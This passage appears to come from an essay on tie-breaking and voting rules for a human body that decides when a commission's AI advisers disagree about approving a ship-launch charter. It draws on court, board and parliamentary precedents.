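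Any response that favours waiting rewards a developer who wants delay. If the commission requires unanimity and waits automatically after a split, any one adviser can veto approval. The nine-vote rule has some of the same weakness, as the last column of the table shows.

The commission should probably choose between these rules by asking whether it could still approve the charter in ten years. If it could, it should wait and research the disagreement unless a large majority of the body votes to approve immediately. If waiting would permanently rule out approval, the twelve people should vote freely, with a simple majority deciding. The commission should decide which case applies before it asks the panel, because a developer who wants delay will argue that there is plenty of time.

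### Rejecting both answers

An umpire can reach a decision that neither arbitrator supported. The twelve people should have the same freedom, because the advisers may both have missed a better option. For example, the body might prefer to launch the ships under a charter that leaves population ethics to the settlers.

The commission needs to distinguish a new proposal from a failure to choose. If the body writes a different charter, nobody has checked it for engineering or legal problems. The commission could put that charter to the panel as a new question, and if the advisers split again, the body would decide. The commission should allow this only once per referral, or the charter could go back and forth indefinitely. If the body rejects both answers without proposing another, the result is the same as waiting, and the commission should record it as a decision to wait.

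A third option also complicates the vote. Suppose five members favour approval, four favour waiting and three want a new charter, so no option has a majority. The body could vote first on the new charter, which would fail nine to three if all the other members opposed it. It could then choose between approval and waiting, and the three members who wanted a new charter would decide that vote. The commission should fix the order of the votes in advance, because a chair who could change it might be able to change the result.

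### Later cases

A decision by the body should settle the case before it but shouldn't bind the body in later cases. A seven-to-five vote for a theory of population ethics doesn't show that the theory is right, and a later body should be able to read the reasons for the vote and reject them. A tied vote should carry no weight as precedent, as in the Supreme Court.

The commission may find this hard to maintain because its officials might treat a narrow vote as settled policy, much as the Oklahoma board felt bound by the earlier rulings.

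AI advisers could turn the body's decisions into precedents too. If developers train new models on those decisions, the models may learn to recommend what the body chose before. The panel would then agree more often, fewer questions would reach people, and the opinion of seven people could become the answer to every similar question. The commission could publish the body's reasons but ask developers not to train its advisers on them.

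Some limit on reopening cases is still necessary. Without one, supporters of the charter could bring it back every month until the body had a sympathetic majority. The commission could require new evidence or a fixed interval, such as ten years, before it asks again. Such a limit protects only decisions to wait, since a launch can't be reopened.

### If the body also divides

The easiest precaution is to appoint thirteen people instead of twelve, with substitutes for anyone who is ill or has a conflict of interest. If approval requires a fixed number of votes, as it did on the Oklahoma board, an absence has the same effect as a vote against. Substitutes prevent a developer from gaining by keeping a member away.

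Giving the chair of a twelve-member body a second vote adds little accuracy. Suppose all twelve are equally good judges and err independently. In a six-six tie, the chair is equally likely to be on the right or the wrong side, so the second vote is right half the time. If the chair is right 70% of the time and each of the others 60%, the second vote is right in about 61% of ties.

Someone who hasn't voted brings a new opinion. A thirteenth person who is right 60% of the time would be right in 60% of ties, and would raise the body's accuracy from about 75% to 77%. This person could follow the proceedings from the start, as an umpire does, and vote only if the others tied.

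The commission might be just as accurate if it followed the majority of its AI advisers. In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, that majority was right on about 61% of splits. But this rule would give the decision back to the AI systems when people were most divided. It would also let a developer who controlled two advisers win with only half the human votes.

Before using any fallback, the commission should check that the tie is real. In Australia in 2000, the vote was tied on a motion against a ruling by Speaker Andrew. Instead of giving a casting vote, he put the question again, because the bells that call members to vote had apparently rung for one minute instead of four. A second vote is fair after a mistake like that, or when the body has received new evidence. Otherwise, repeated votes mainly put pressure on whoever is most willing to give in.

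If the tie is real and the commission can still approve the charter later, it should wait, set a date for the next vote and list the facts in dispute. If waiting would end the chance to launch, the thirteenth person should decide. The commission has to name that person before the advisers answer, or use a rule that settles who it is without anyone choosing on the day. The International Court of Justice has such a rule for an unusual procedure in which its judges fill vacant seats themselves. If their votes are equal, the eldest judge decides.
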